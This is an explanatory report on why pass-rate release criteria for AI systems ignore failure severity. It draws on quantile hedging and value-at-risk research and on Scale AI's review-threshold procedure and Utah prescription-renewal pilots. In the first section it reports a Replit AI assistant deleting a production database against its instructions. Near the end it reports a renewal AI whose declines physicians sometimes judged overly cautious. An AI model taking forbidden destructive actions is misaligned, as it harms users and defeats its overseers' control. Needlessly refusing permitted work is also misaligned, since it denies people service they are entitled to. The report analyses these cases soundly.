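# Target pass rates as release criteria for AI systems, and the severity of the failures they allow

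## Release criteria and the ways to count failure

A release criterion is a condition a system must meet before it may go into use. The developer, a buyer, or a regulator may set it. For an artificial intelligence (AI) system that carries out tasks, such as answering customers or auditing medical records, the simplest criterion is a target pass rate. The pass rate is the share of tasks or test cases on which the system meets a yes-or-no definition of success. A buyer who asks for 99.5 percent accepts up to 5 failures in 1,000 tasks.

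Success rates are already the main measure in testing AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools (they edit files, place orders, change records) as well as write text. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that a success rate counts a badly formatted answer the same as a deleted file. In one of their cases, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it, and a success rate would count this as one failed task.

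A pass rate leaves out the loss, which is the harm from one task or one period, measured on a stated scale such as dollars or injuries. The loss is zero when nothing goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A pass rate measures only the probability, and does so only if the definition of success tracks harm, since a system can complete a task and do damage on the way. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume from here on that a passed task has a loss of zero.

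### Two systems with the same pass rate

Two hypothetical systems, A and B, each fail on 5 tasks in 1,000. Every failure of A costs $100. B's failures cost $100 in 98 percent of cases and $1,000,000 in the other 2 percent. These are true long-run rates, not estimates from testing. A buyer whose only criterion is a 99.5 percent pass rate must accept both systems, because both meet it exactly.

In a million tasks, each system fails about 5,000 times. System A's failures cost $500,000 in total, while System B's cost about $100.5 million. Of B's total, $100 million comes from 100 failures, or one in every 10,000 tasks.

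Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori made an earlier, similar comparison in finance in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* (2001), using two portfolios worth 1,000 euros each. In the worst 5 percent of cases, one portfolio loses exactly 100 euros and the other loses 100 euros or more, because it includes short futures positions, which are bets on a falling price with no limit on the loss. Value at risk, the measure that banks and regulators then relied on, was 100 euros for both.

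An exceedance curve shows the difference between A and B. For each size of loss, it gives the probability of a larger loss. At a loss of zero, both curves are at 0.5 percent, and this is the only point that a pass rate determines. At $100, A's curve falls to zero, while B's falls to 0.01 percent and stays there until $1,000,000.

An obvious fix is to multiply how often a system fails by how bad its failures are. Rabanser and colleagues do this in their safety score, which is one minus the probability that an agent violates a constraint times the average severity of a violation. They weight severity at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Suppose every failure of A and B violates a constraint, and a $100 failure counts as low severity and a $1,000,000 failure as high. A then scores 0.99875 and B about 0.99868, although B's average loss per task is about 200 times A's. A severity scale whose top weight is only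 four times its bottom one can therefore hide the difference in losses almost as well as a pass rate does. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability average because the average would hide rare catastrophes, and they treat any worsening of the safety metrics as something hard limits should govern.

### Chance constraints

A target pass rate is a kind of chance constraint, a requirement that some condition hold with at least a given probability. Planners have used such constraints for decades. The idea comes from operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) presents a method for planning over time under uncertainty. In their later paper, *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963), a plan may violate its constraints with up to a stated probability.

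Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, give the standard form. The planner chooses a decision *x* that minimises a cost *f(x)*, subject to

Prob{ *F(x, ξ)* ≤ 0 } ≥ 1 − *α*.

Here *ξ* stands for everything the planner cannot foresee, *F(x, ξ)* ≤ 0 is the condition, and *α* is the tolerated probability of breaking it. Replacing *F* with the loss from a task and setting *α* to 0.005 gives a 99.5 percent pass rate. Nemirovski and Shapiro describe the constraint as a compromise, because a planner would like the condition to hold in every case but that may cost too much or be impossible. The constraint limits how often *F* exceeds zero, but not by how much.

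In operations research, *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981) compares chance-constrained programming with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner also pays to correct any violation, so a large violation costs more than a small one. The paper argues that much of the practical usefulness is lost when a planner moves from recourse to chance constraints, and it calls chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". The mathematics also gives no reason to require 99.5 percent rather than some other probability, and *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) notes that modellers have little guidance on which to choose.

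Evaluators of AI now use the same form. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure from Scale AI for deciding whether an agent qualifies for a particular business workflow. The procedure searches over oversight policies, which are rules for deciding which outputs a human reviews before they take effect. The evaluator picks the cheapest policy that meets a reliability target, then checks it statistically on held-out cases. In Scale Labs' *The Cost of Reliable AI*, the cost per case is the cost of running the model plus the cost of a human review times the fraction of cases reviewed. That formula has no term for the harm a failed case does. Each workflow has its own definition of success, so a careful buyer can define success to exclude grave errors, but all failures under that definition still count the same.

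### Hedging, and four ways to limit a shortfall

Finding the cheapest protection that succeeds with a fixed probability closely resembles a problem in finance that has a well-developed theory.

A hedge is a position that gains when something else the holder owns or owes does badly. In an example from Virginia Tech, a farmer expects to deliver 5,000 bushels of corn in November and worries in May that the price will fall. The farmer sells one December futures contract, which sets a price now for corn at a later date. If the price then drops by 50 cents a bushel, the crop brings in $2,500 less, but the farmer can buy the contract back for about $2,500 less than it sold for, so the loss and gain roughly cancel. If the price rises instead, the farmer loses on the contract what the crop gains. CME Group's *Understanding the Role of Hedgers* gives a similar example of a corn farmer.

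Sellers of options face a harder version of this problem. Someone who sells a call option gives the buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a later date. If the share ends above that price, the seller owes the difference, so the size of the obligation depends on the market. To hedge, the seller sets aside some capital and trades the share until that date. The shortfall is the part of the obligation *H* that the hedge's final value *V* doesn't cover, which is *H* − *V* if that is positive and zero otherwise. In a complete market, trading can reproduce any such obligation exactly, so a seller with enough capital can avoid a shortfall, but many markets are incomplete.

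**Superhedging** means holding enough capital to cover the obligation in every possible outcome. It also works in incomplete markets, but Föllmer and Leukert note in *Quantile Hedging* that it often costs too much to be practical.

Föllmer and Leukert propose **quantile hedging** as an alternative to a perfect hedge. It finds the cheapest hedge whose probability of no shortfall reaches a fixed level, such as 99 percent. In one of their examples, a seller who accepts a 1 percent chance of a shortfall needs 25 percent less capital than a perfect hedge requires. They concede that the criterion is weak because it scores any shortfall as one and the absence of a shortfall as zero, whatever the amount.

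**Value at risk** is the loss that is exceeded with only a given small probability. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, restate it as the *minimum* loss in the worst few percent of cases. At the 99.5 percent level, value at risk is zero for both A and B. European law uses the same level, over a one-year period, to set insurers' capital (the text is in EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*).

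Sarykalin and colleagues show that a chance constraint is equivalent to a ceiling on value at risk, so a buyer who requires a 99.5 percent pass rate is requiring a value at risk of zero at that level. Raising the level does not separate the two systems until it passes 99.99 percent. Value at risk is $100 for both systems at 99.9 percent and at 99.99 percent, but just above 99.99 percent, B's jumps to $1,000,000.

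**Expected shortfall**, also known as conditional value at risk or CVaR, is the average loss in a given worst fraction of cases. For the worst 0.5 percent of tasks, it is $100 for A and $20,098 for B. Sarykalin and colleagues prefer it for most optimisation, but warn that it depends more than value at risk does on accurate estimates of the rare large losses. Föllmer and Leukert use "expected shortfall" for the average shortfall over all cases, which this report calls the mean shortfall.

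### How far the analogy goes

The parts of a hedging problem match the parts of a release decision as follows.

| Hedging an obligation | Releasing an AI system |
|---|---|
| Obligation: what the seller will owe | Harm that safeguards should prevent |
| Capital: what the seller sets aside for the hedge | Spending on safeguards and human review |
| Success set: the market outcomes in which the hedge covers the obligation | The tasks the system passes |
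| Shortfall: the part of the obligation left uncovered | Harm that safeguards fail to prevent |

The match is inexact in several ways. Options trade on a market, and their prices reflect what a future obligation is worth today, but there is no such market for harms from AI. The closest equivalent would be insurance. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes insurers who cannot price the risk with confidence because they lack data on the frequency and severity of losses. State commissioners in the United States have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages from corporate policies. There is a small specialty market, where Munich Re, for instance, insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. The highest coverage limits in this market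 are $25 million to $50 million per customer.

The probability estimates are a second weak point. Föllmer and Leukert calculate the probability of success from a mathematical model of share prices, but for an AI system somebody has to estimate it from tests or from experience in use. Real traders have to estimate too, and Acerbi and colleagues warn that a reassuring value at risk of 100 euros could be off by 10,000 euros in either direction. But traders at least have long price records. CSIS adds that many businesses depend on the same few underlying models, so one fault could set off thousands of losses at once, and a count of failures on separate test tasks would give little sign of that.

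The seller of a call option can hedge by trading the share to replicate the option's payoff, because the share's price determines what the seller will owe. No trading strategy can replicate the harm from an AI agent's failure. No asset gains $1,000,000 when an agent wipes a customer's database, and nobody can compute the exact sum that would cancel the harm. Reviewers and software restrictions can reduce it. Insurance, where a company can buy it, pays out after the damage and does not undo an injury.

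An option seller settles one obligation on one date, so a 99 percent chance of success describes a single event. But an AI system may perform a million tasks in a year, so a failure with a probability of one in 10,000 per task is almost certain to occur at least once.

None of this changes what the two problems have in common. A quantile hedger and a buyer with a target pass rate both minimise cost while counting every failure equally, however severe, and that way of counting doesn't require a market, a price or a replicating strategy. Research in finance shows what such a rule leads people to buy and provides some alternatives with known costs. Is a pass rate enough to decide whether an AI system may go into use, and if not, what should the release criterion add?

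## Quantile hedging: the cheapest hedge with a fixed probability of success

A buyer who sets a target pass rate leaves the supplier to decide which tasks fail. Similarly, an option seller who accepts a small chance of a shortfall must decide in which outcomes the shortfall will occur. Föllmer and Leukert published an exact mathematical description of the cheapest choice in 1999. Föllmer had proposed the idea in 1995, after a talk about Kulldorff's work on maximising the chance of reaching a target sum by a deadline. In *Error analysis for the numerical approximation of the quantile hedging problem*, Bénézet, Nefzaoui-Blanchard and Pulido (2026) state the problem in the same form and study how accurately a computer can approximate the answer.

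### Choosing the outcomes to cover

For an obligation *H*, a starting capital *V*₀ and a hedge with the final value *V*, the problem is to

minimise *V*₀ subject to Prob{ *V* ≥ *H* } ≥ 1 − *ε*,

where *ε* is the tolerated probability of a shortfall. The hedge's value must also never fall below zero. Bouchard (2010), in *Portfolio management under risk contraints*, includes a floor of this kind to avoid degenerate answers. Without one, the seller could take on unlimited debts in the few outcomes where failure is acceptable and use the proceeds to pay for success everywhere else.

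Föllmer and Leukert first turn this trading problem into a choice of outcomes. The hedge is worth at least *H* inside the success set *A* and at least zero outside it. It is therefore worth at least as much as a contract that pays *H* inside *A* and nothing outside, so it can't cost less. In a complete market the seller can replicate that contract, so the contract's price is the lowest cost of succeeding on *A*.

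To find that price, the seller needs a second set of probabilities, the *pricing probabilities*, which follow from the prices of traded assets. In a complete market with no riskless profits and an interest rate of zero, the price of any payout equals its average under these probabilities. They differ from the real probabilities because people will pay more for a dollar in a bad year than in a good one. The seller has to find a set *A* of outcomes whose real probability is at least 1 − *ε* and on which the obligation costs as little as possible under the pricing probabilities.

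A hypothetical obligation with four possible outcomes shows how this works. The cost of cover is the pricing probability times the payout.

| Outcome | Real probability | Pricing probability | Payout owed | Cost of cover | Cost per percentage point of real probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 58% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 10 | 3 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 9% | 10% | 20 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 1% | 2% | 100 | 2 | 2.00 |

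Covering every outcome costs 7. A seller who tolerates a 1 percent chance of a shortfall should leave out outcome 4, which reduces the capital needed to 5. With a tolerance of 10 percent, the seller should also leave out outcome 3, which reduces it to 3. In both cases the seller leaves out outcomes in order of the last column, highest figure first, until the tolerance is used up.

Föllmer and Leukert derive the general rule from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. A statistician who tests a hypothesis has to choose which observations will count against it. For a given rate of false alarms, the best choice is the set of observations that are most probable under the rival hypothesis relative to the one under test. In the hedging problem, the tolerated probability of a shortfall takes the place of the false-alarm rate, and the capital saved takes the place of the test's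 power to detect a false hypothesis. The seller ranks outcomes by

(pricing probability × payout) ÷ real probability

and drops them from the top until their real probabilities add up to *ε*. A large payout moves an outcome up this ranking, but so does a high market price for money in that outcome. The seller drops whatever costs most to cover per unit of probability, which may or may not be the worst outcome.

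Sometimes no cutoff in the ranking gives a failure probability of exactly *ε*. A seller in the four-outcome example who tolerates 5 percent would drop outcome 4 and then want to drop 4 of the 9 percentage points in outcome 3. For such cases, Föllmer and Leukert relax the criterion by replacing the probability of success with the average *success ratio*, which is the fraction of the obligation that the hedge covers, up to a maximum of one. The seller then covers five-ninths of the obligation in outcome 3, and the average success ratio is exactly 95 percent. In models where prices vary continuously, this complication usually doesn't arise.

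### Full payment or none

The resulting hedge replicates what Föllmer and Leukert call a knockout option, which pays the whole obligation in the success set and nothing outside it. *On the shortfall risk control* (Barski, 2014) points out that this leaves the risk "completely unhedged" in the remaining outcomes, and calls the method "a risky tool for minimizing the risk".

The reason is that a shortfall is scored as all or nothing, with what Föllmer and Leukert describe as "a very simple binary loss function". Cutting a shortfall from $1,000,000 to $100 has no value under this function, because any shortfall above zero scores one. So a seller who has given up on an outcome has no reason to spend anything on it, and the money goes to outcomes that can still count as successes. Föllmer and Leukert suggest using loss functions that grow with the shortfall instead. Under the simplest of these,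 the seller minimises the mean shortfall.

The hedge is also awkward to carry out because its payout jumps from the full obligation to zero at the edge of the success set. Bouchard warns that if the share price is near that edge shortly before the end, the number of shares the seller must hold can become extremely large.

### A call option

Föllmer and Leukert work through a call option in the Black-Scholes model, where the share price moves randomly with a constant volatility *σ* and a constant average growth rate, or drift, *m*. In their example, *σ* is 1, *m* is 0.5 and the interest rate is zero. The share starts at a price of 1, and the option lets its buyer purchase it for 0.5 after 10 periods. A perfect hedge costs 0.921.

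With these numbers, the cost of cover per unit of probability rises steadily with the final share price. The seller therefore drops all final prices above some cut-off *c* and covers everything below it. The logarithm of the final price has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 10, so the cut-off for a tolerance of 0.5 percent is exp(2.576 × √10), or about 3,448. The seller saves

Φ((5 − ln *c*)/√10) − 0.5 × Φ(−(5 + ln *c*)/√10),

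where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For *c* = 3,448 this comes to 0.160, and the capital falls from 0.921 to 0.761.

| Tolerated probability of a shortfall | Capital as a share of the full price | Final share price above which the hedge pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 58 |
| 5% | 0.49 | 182 |
| 1% | 0.75 | 1,566 |
| 0.5% | 0.83 | 3,448 |

The capital shares for 10, 5 and 1 percent come from Föllmer and Leukert, who print 0.49 where a recalculation gives 0.485. The row for 0.5 percent and all the cut-off prices are calculated from their formulas.

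With a 0.5 percent chance of failure allowed, the seller needs about 17 percent less capital than for a perfect hedge, and the hedge fails only if the share ends above roughly 3,450 times its starting price. In that case, the hedge pays nothing and the seller owes at least 3,447, about 3,700 times the cost of a perfect hedge. The average shortfall in these cases is about 21,400 in the same model. These rare outcomes account for about 72 percent of the option's average payout at the real probabilities, and the seller can leave all of them uncovered while meeting a 99.5 percent target exactly.

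The table also shows why a seller would want to stop short of 100 percent. Moving from 90 to 95 percent success costs about 3 percent of the full price per percentage point, while the last half point, from 99.5 to 100 percent, costs about 35 percent of the full price per point. Bénézet and colleagues prove that, in the models they study, the minimum capital is a convex function of the success probability, so each extra point costs at least as much as the one before. A seller in this example who sets aside nothing still succeeds 41 percent of the time, because the option often expires worthless.

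These parameters are far from those of an ordinary share, and they exaggerate both the savings and the losses. With milder ones (one year, a volatility of 30 percent, a drift of 5 percent, and a strike equal to the starting price of 1), a perfect hedge costs 0.119. Tolerating a 0.5 percent chance of a shortfall saves only 3.6 percent of that. The cheaper hedge fails if the share price rises above 2.18, and the seller then owes at least 1.18, about ten times the cost of the perfect hedge. The saving is much smaller than with the earlier parameters, but the hedge still pays in full up to the cut-off price and nothing above it.

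### When the failures fall in the middle

In both calculations the outcomes that the seller drops are also the worst ones. Föllmer and Leukert show that this need not happen. For a call with strike *K*, the cost of cover per unit of probability at a final share price *x* is proportional to

(*x* − *K*) × *x*^(−*m*/*σ*²).

If the drift *m* is no greater than *σ*², this rises with *x* for all prices above the strike. If the drift is higher, it rises to a peak and then falls towards zero, because the pricing probabilities of very high share prices become tiny relative to their real probabilities. Covering very high prices therefore costs little for the probability of success it adds. The success set consists of prices below a lower cut-off and prices above an upper cut-off, and the hedge fails only between them.

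This can happen with ordinary numbers. Suppose a one-year call has a strike of 1, on a share that starts at 1 with a volatility of 20 percent and a drift of 8 percent. A seller who tolerates a 0.5 percent chance of a shortfall leaves final prices between about 1.78 and 2.29 uncovered. Above 2.29, where the seller owes most, the hedge pays in full. The seller is no more concerned with severity than in the earlier example, and covers the largest payouts only because they are cheap to cover.

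Barski keeps the success probability as the objective but caps the shortfall in every outcome. For a call option with a constant cap, the best hedge pays the full obligation when the share price is low or high, and the obligation minus the cap when the price is in a middle band. The cap changes which outcomes are best to leave partly uncovered, because the seller no longer saves more by underpaying a huge payout than a moderate one.

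A ceiling on the shortfall uses up capital that could have raised the success rate. In Föllmer and Leukert's example, 75 percent of the full price buys a 99 percent chance of no shortfall, but in the other 1 percent of cases the shortfall is at least 1,566. By my calculation, almost the same sum buys a hedge whose shortfall never exceeds 10 but which has some shortfall in 59 percent of cases. A buyer who compared only success rates would choose the first hedge, since the second succeeds only 41 percent of the time, but a seller with limited reserves might survive only with the second.

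### An investor with a limit on value at risk

A seller who uses quantile hedging chooses what to cover, but the obligation is fixed in advance, so the shortfall can never exceed *H*, the amount the seller would lose with no hedge. An investor also chooses how much risk to take. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, find that a rational investor under a limit on value at risk has larger losses in the worst outcomes than one with no limit.

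Their investor starts with a given sum, trades shares and a riskless bond in a complete market, and wants the highest expected utility from final wealth *W*. Utility rises with wealth but by less and less, so the investor dislikes risk. The limit requires that

Prob{ *W* ≥ floor } ≥ 1 − *α*.

The limit has no effect when *α* = 1. When *α* = 0, the investor must stay at or above the floor in every outcome, which is known as portfolio insurance.

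Basak and Shapiro order the outcomes by the price of a dollar in each one relative to its probability. This price is low when the stock market has done well and high when it has done badly. The investor's best final wealth then falls into three regions:

- In good outcomes, the investor's wealth varies with the market, as it would without a limit, but at a somewhat lower level.
- In intermediate outcomes, the investor buys full insurance, and wealth equals the floor exactly.
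- In the worst outcomes, which together have a probability of exactly *α*, the investor has no insurance, and wealth drops abruptly to well below the floor.

The investor leaves the worst outcomes uninsured for the same reason that the option seller leaves the most expensive ones unhedged. A dollar of protection costs the most in those outcomes, and a small breach and a ruinous one count the same under the limit. The boundary of the uninsured region depends only on *α* and the market, so investors leave the same outcomes uninsured whatever their wealth or tolerance for risk.

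In the worst outcomes, an investor with the limit loses more than one without it, because the investor must pay for insurance in the intermediate outcomes by accepting less wealth in both the good outcomes and the worst ones. Basak and Shapiro illustrate their model with a starting wealth of 1, a floor of 0.9, a horizon of one year and an *α* of 1 percent, for an investor with logarithmic utility. By calculation from their formulas, the limit lowers wealth by about 11 percent in both of the uninsured regions. As conditions worsen past the boundary between the intermediate and worst outcomes, the investor's wealth falls from 0.90 to about 0.40, while an investor without a limit would have about 0.45.

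For a standard family of utility functions, with a constant interest rate and a constant reward for risk, Basak and Shapiro prove that the limit never reduces the average extreme loss and can increase it. When the market has fallen and the outcome is still uncertain, the investor puts a larger share of wealth into stocks than someone with no limit would, in the hope of getting back to the floor. The investor meets the floor if the market recovers but takes large losses if it keeps falling.

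This effect is modest. In the one-year example, the average loss below the floor in the worst 1 percent of outcomes is about 0.55 with the limit and 0.51 without it. Across Basak and Shapiro's wider set of cases, losses in the worst outcomes are 1 to 10 percent larger with the limit. Without the limit, the investor in the example would finish below the floor about 28 percent of the time. Counting all outcomes, the limit reduces the average loss below the floor from about 0.051 to about 0.005. It would therefore suit a regulator concerned with average losses, but perhaps not one concerned with bank failures in a crash.

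As a remedy, Basak and Shapiro propose a limit on expected losses, which caps the present value of shortfalls below the floor rather than their probability. The investor still ends up below the floor in the worst outcomes, because protection is most expensive there, but now partly insures against them. Wealth in those outcomes is higher than with no limit and no longer drops abruptly at the boundary, and the investor never holds a larger share of stocks than an investor without the limit would.

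Basak and Shapiro often find that losses in the worst outcomes are 2 to 10 times as large under a value-at-risk limit as under a cap on expected losses. For an investor with logarithmic utility, a three-month horizon, an *α* of 5 percent and a cap on expected losses of 1 percent of starting wealth, the ratio is 1.92. For more cautious investors over short horizons, it is close to one. In these cases, a value-at-risk limit increases losses by at most 10 percent compared with having no limit, so the larger ratios come mostly from how much the cap on expected losses reduces them.

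### Ignoring severity and increasing it

By definition, quantile hedging, value at risk and pass rates take no account of how severe failures are, however people respond to them. It does not follow from the definition that optimising against such a criterion makes failures more severe. *On the asymptotic shape of quantile surfaces* (2026) lists insensitivity to severity among the standard objections to value at risk, and reports that the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, has since replaced value at risk with expected shortfall as its measure of market risk.

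Whether optimisation increases severity depends on what the optimiser can control and how the limit applies. *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* (2008) disputes Basak and Shapiro's conclusion because they set the limit only once, for wealth on a single date. The paper argues that risk managers in practice keep recalculating value at risk as the portfolio changes. In its model with this recalculation, a trader under a limit always takes less risk than one without, and extreme losses become less likely. Basak and Shapiro mention that they also analysed a repeatedly applied limit and found the same three-region structure, but their article omits the details.

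*The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) helps explain why recalculation can make such a difference. In its model, the risk manager continually calculates how much the current holdings could lose over a short period if left unchanged. For a trader who holds only a share and a bond, that loss grows in proportion to the size of the position, so a sufficiently strict limit on value at risk caps the position itself. The trader can no longer follow a strategy that nearly always meets the limit but occasionally loses a fortune. A pass rate measured once before release is more like Basak and Shapiro's limit, because it limits how often the system fails overall but doesn't cap what the system can do in a single task.

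The result also depends on the trader's preferences. Basak and Shapiro's investor dislikes large losses and would partly limit them even without a rule. Armstrong (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, considers traders who care little about extreme losses, for example because someone else will bear them. In many standard market models, one-off limits on value at risk or expected shortfall don't restrain these traders at all. They can satisfy either limit with a position that pays a small amount nearly every time and loses an enormous sum with a tiny probability. Armstrong finds that a limit based on the utility of someone who dislikes large losses, even mildly, can restrain them. Armstrong and colleagues find that recalculating a limit continuously can also work if the limit is strict enough relative to the share's expected return for its risk. But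 they argue that even continuous limits on expected shortfall fail once the trader can buy and sell derivatives, because the trader can keep renewing short-lived bets that satisfy the limit at every moment.

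## Pass rates as release criteria for AI systems

Scale AI's READY procedure closely follows the logic of quantile hedging, with human review in place of capital. Chatrath and colleagues consider a company that would rarely leave an agent unattended and wants to know which of its outputs a person should check. An agent that gets 80 percent of cases right may be fit for such a company, depending on whether anyone can identify the 20 percent it gets wrong and how much the checking costs.

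### Turning a finished task into a one or a zero

An evaluator runs the agent on a sample of cases and takes several measurements of each run, such as whether the answer is correct and whether the evidence supports it. A *success predicate*, which the company defines in advance, converts these measurements into a number, *u*, which is 1 if the run meets every required condition and 0 if it doesn't. The reliability of an oversight policy is the average of *u*, or the probability that a randomly chosen case succeeds when the company follows that policy. The evaluator keeps the original measurements but calculates reliability from *u* alone.

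The simplest oversight policy is accept-or-escalate. The agent finishes a case and states how confident it is. If its confidence is at or above a threshold *τ*, the company accepts the result unseen, and otherwise a person reviews it. The reliability of this policy is

*R(τ)* = *c(τ)* × *a(τ)* + (1 − *c(τ)*) × *a*ₕ,

where *c* is the share of cases the company accepts without review, *a* is the success rate among those cases, and *a*ₕ is the success rate of the cases that go to a reviewer. In the same notation, the cost per case described in the first section is

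*C(τ)* = *k*ₘ + *k*ₕ × (1 − *c(τ)*),

where *k*ₘ is the cost of running the agent and *k*ₕ is the cost of one review. The company wants the threshold with the lowest cost at which *R* still reaches its target.

A hypothetical agent costs $1 per case and is right 75 percent of the time. A review costs $20, and reviewers get 90 percent of their cases right.

| Accepted without review | Success rate among accepted cases | Reliability | Cost per case |
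|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 75.0% | $1 |
| 80% | 80% | 82.0% | $5 |
| 70% | 83% | 85.1% | $7 |
| 60% | 85% | 87.0% | $9 |

With a target of 85 percent, the company should accept 70 percent of cases and pay $7 for each. Since every review costs the same, the cheapest policy is the one with the fewest reviews. Under that policy, the company chooses which cases to review based on the agent's confidence, not on the harm an error would do.

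A threshold tends to look better on the cases used to select it than on new ones. Chatrath and colleagues therefore choose the threshold on one group of cases, freeze it, and measure the policy's reliability on a separate group. The policy qualifies only if the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval (one-sided, so that only overestimates count as errors) reaches the target. A company whose policy fails may not adjust the threshold and retest on the same cases. It needs new cases, and repeated runs of an old case don't count as new.

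### Sixteen systems on a clinical audit

Chatrath and colleagues applied the procedure to audits of patient records. In one type of case, the agent must determine whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the record, applies the relevant clinical standard and answers "yes", "no" or "indeterminate", in the last case specifying whether data are missing or the case is medically ambiguous. A run succeeds if the answer matches the reference verdict. Chatrath and colleagues ran sixteen systems on 750 cases each, using half of the cases to choose the thresholds and the other half to test them.

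Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right on 90 percent of the cases that the policies escalated, but nobody reviewed those cases. The table shows six of the systems at a reliability target of 76 percent.

| System | Accuracy with no review | Cases sent to review | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
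| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% | Yes |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with every case reviewed |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs about a third more review because its stated confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. If someone picks one right and one wrong answer at random, Sonnet 5 gives the right one higher confidence about 68 percent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 60 percent for GPT-5.4. A company that knew only the two accuracy figures would expect to pay about the same for either.

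The amount of review at a single target is only a rough measure, though. Qwen's confidence separates right from wrong answers better than MiniMax's does, yet Qwen needs nearly twice as much review. Systems tend to state only a few confidence levels, so the available thresholds are far apart, and the threshold Qwen needed to meet the target overshot it by a wide margin. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five levels, and none of them gave a workable threshold short of reviewing everything. Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems over a range of targets for this reason.

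GLM-5.2 needed the least review of all sixteen systems, but its estimated reliability was only 0.2 percentage points above the target, too little to pass the statistical test. Chatrath and colleagues had already aimed 5 points above the target when they chose the thresholds, to make such failures rarer. Over the full range of targets, 95 percent of policies qualified with this margin and 46 percent without it.

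The results depend heavily on the assumption about reviewers. If reviewers get 90 percent of their cases right, no policy in the study can exceed 90 percent reliability, so none of the sixteen systems could meet a 99.5 percent target. If reviewers get only 80 percent right, the average share of cases that need review rises from 53 to 76 percent, and most policies send every case to a person. Chatrath and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They recommend that future evaluations measure how well reviewers perform.

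Sonnet 5's policy accepts 264 of the 375 test cases without review, and about 43 of those verdicts are wrong, as calculated from the published figures. Overlooking a kidney injury counts as one failure, and so does calling a case medically ambiguous when the right answer was that data were missing. The first error could hide harm that a hospital's procedures cause to patients, while the second might only lead someone to look at the file again.

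Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge this in one sentence: "Reliability treats every unsuccessful execution as the same binary event." When some failures are much worse than others, they let the company add a second constraint, which assigns a loss to every run and caps some measure of the risk, such as the probability of a specified severe event or the conditional value at risk. In the clinical audit, the systems qualified on reliability alone. They also warn that a small sample may contain too few severe cases to support an estimate.

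### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah lets companies test AI systems under temporary exemptions from its regulations. Two of the systems renew prescriptions, and in both trials the state tracks how often physicians agree with the AI. This rate is a binding threshold for one company and one piece of evidence among several for the other.

Doctronic's system asks patients about side effects, other medicines and allergies, and then decides whether to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new treatment or renew controlled substances. The company's safety plan, part of the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision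 afterwards. From then on, they check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

The plan lists the physicians' agreement rate as a benchmark but gives no figure for it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) requires "consistent safety" before the second phase but also gives no rate. The document is a letter to the state's medical licensing board, where 11 of the 14 members had called for an immediate suspension of the trial. Officials refused because physicians were still approving every renewal, and said the state could change or cancel the trial if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks.

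Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, they asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. The figure rises to 97 percent if a recommendation counts as correct when either physician approved it. When the AI declined to renew, physicians thought it was right in 69 percent of cases and overly cautious in the rest. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since begun an independent review.

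Utah also looks at how serious the disagreements are, which the agreement rate doesn't measure. About three months into the trial, Doctronic had rated them on a published scale of medical risk, and every case it reported fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The same update says nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but this is weaker evidence, because a physician had to authorise every prescription and could stop a dangerous one.

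TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that the second company, Legion, has to meet fixed rates before it can move to the next stage. Physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. This allows up to four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Needlessly refusing to renew an antidepressant and renewing one for a patient who is becoming manic would each count as one disagreement.

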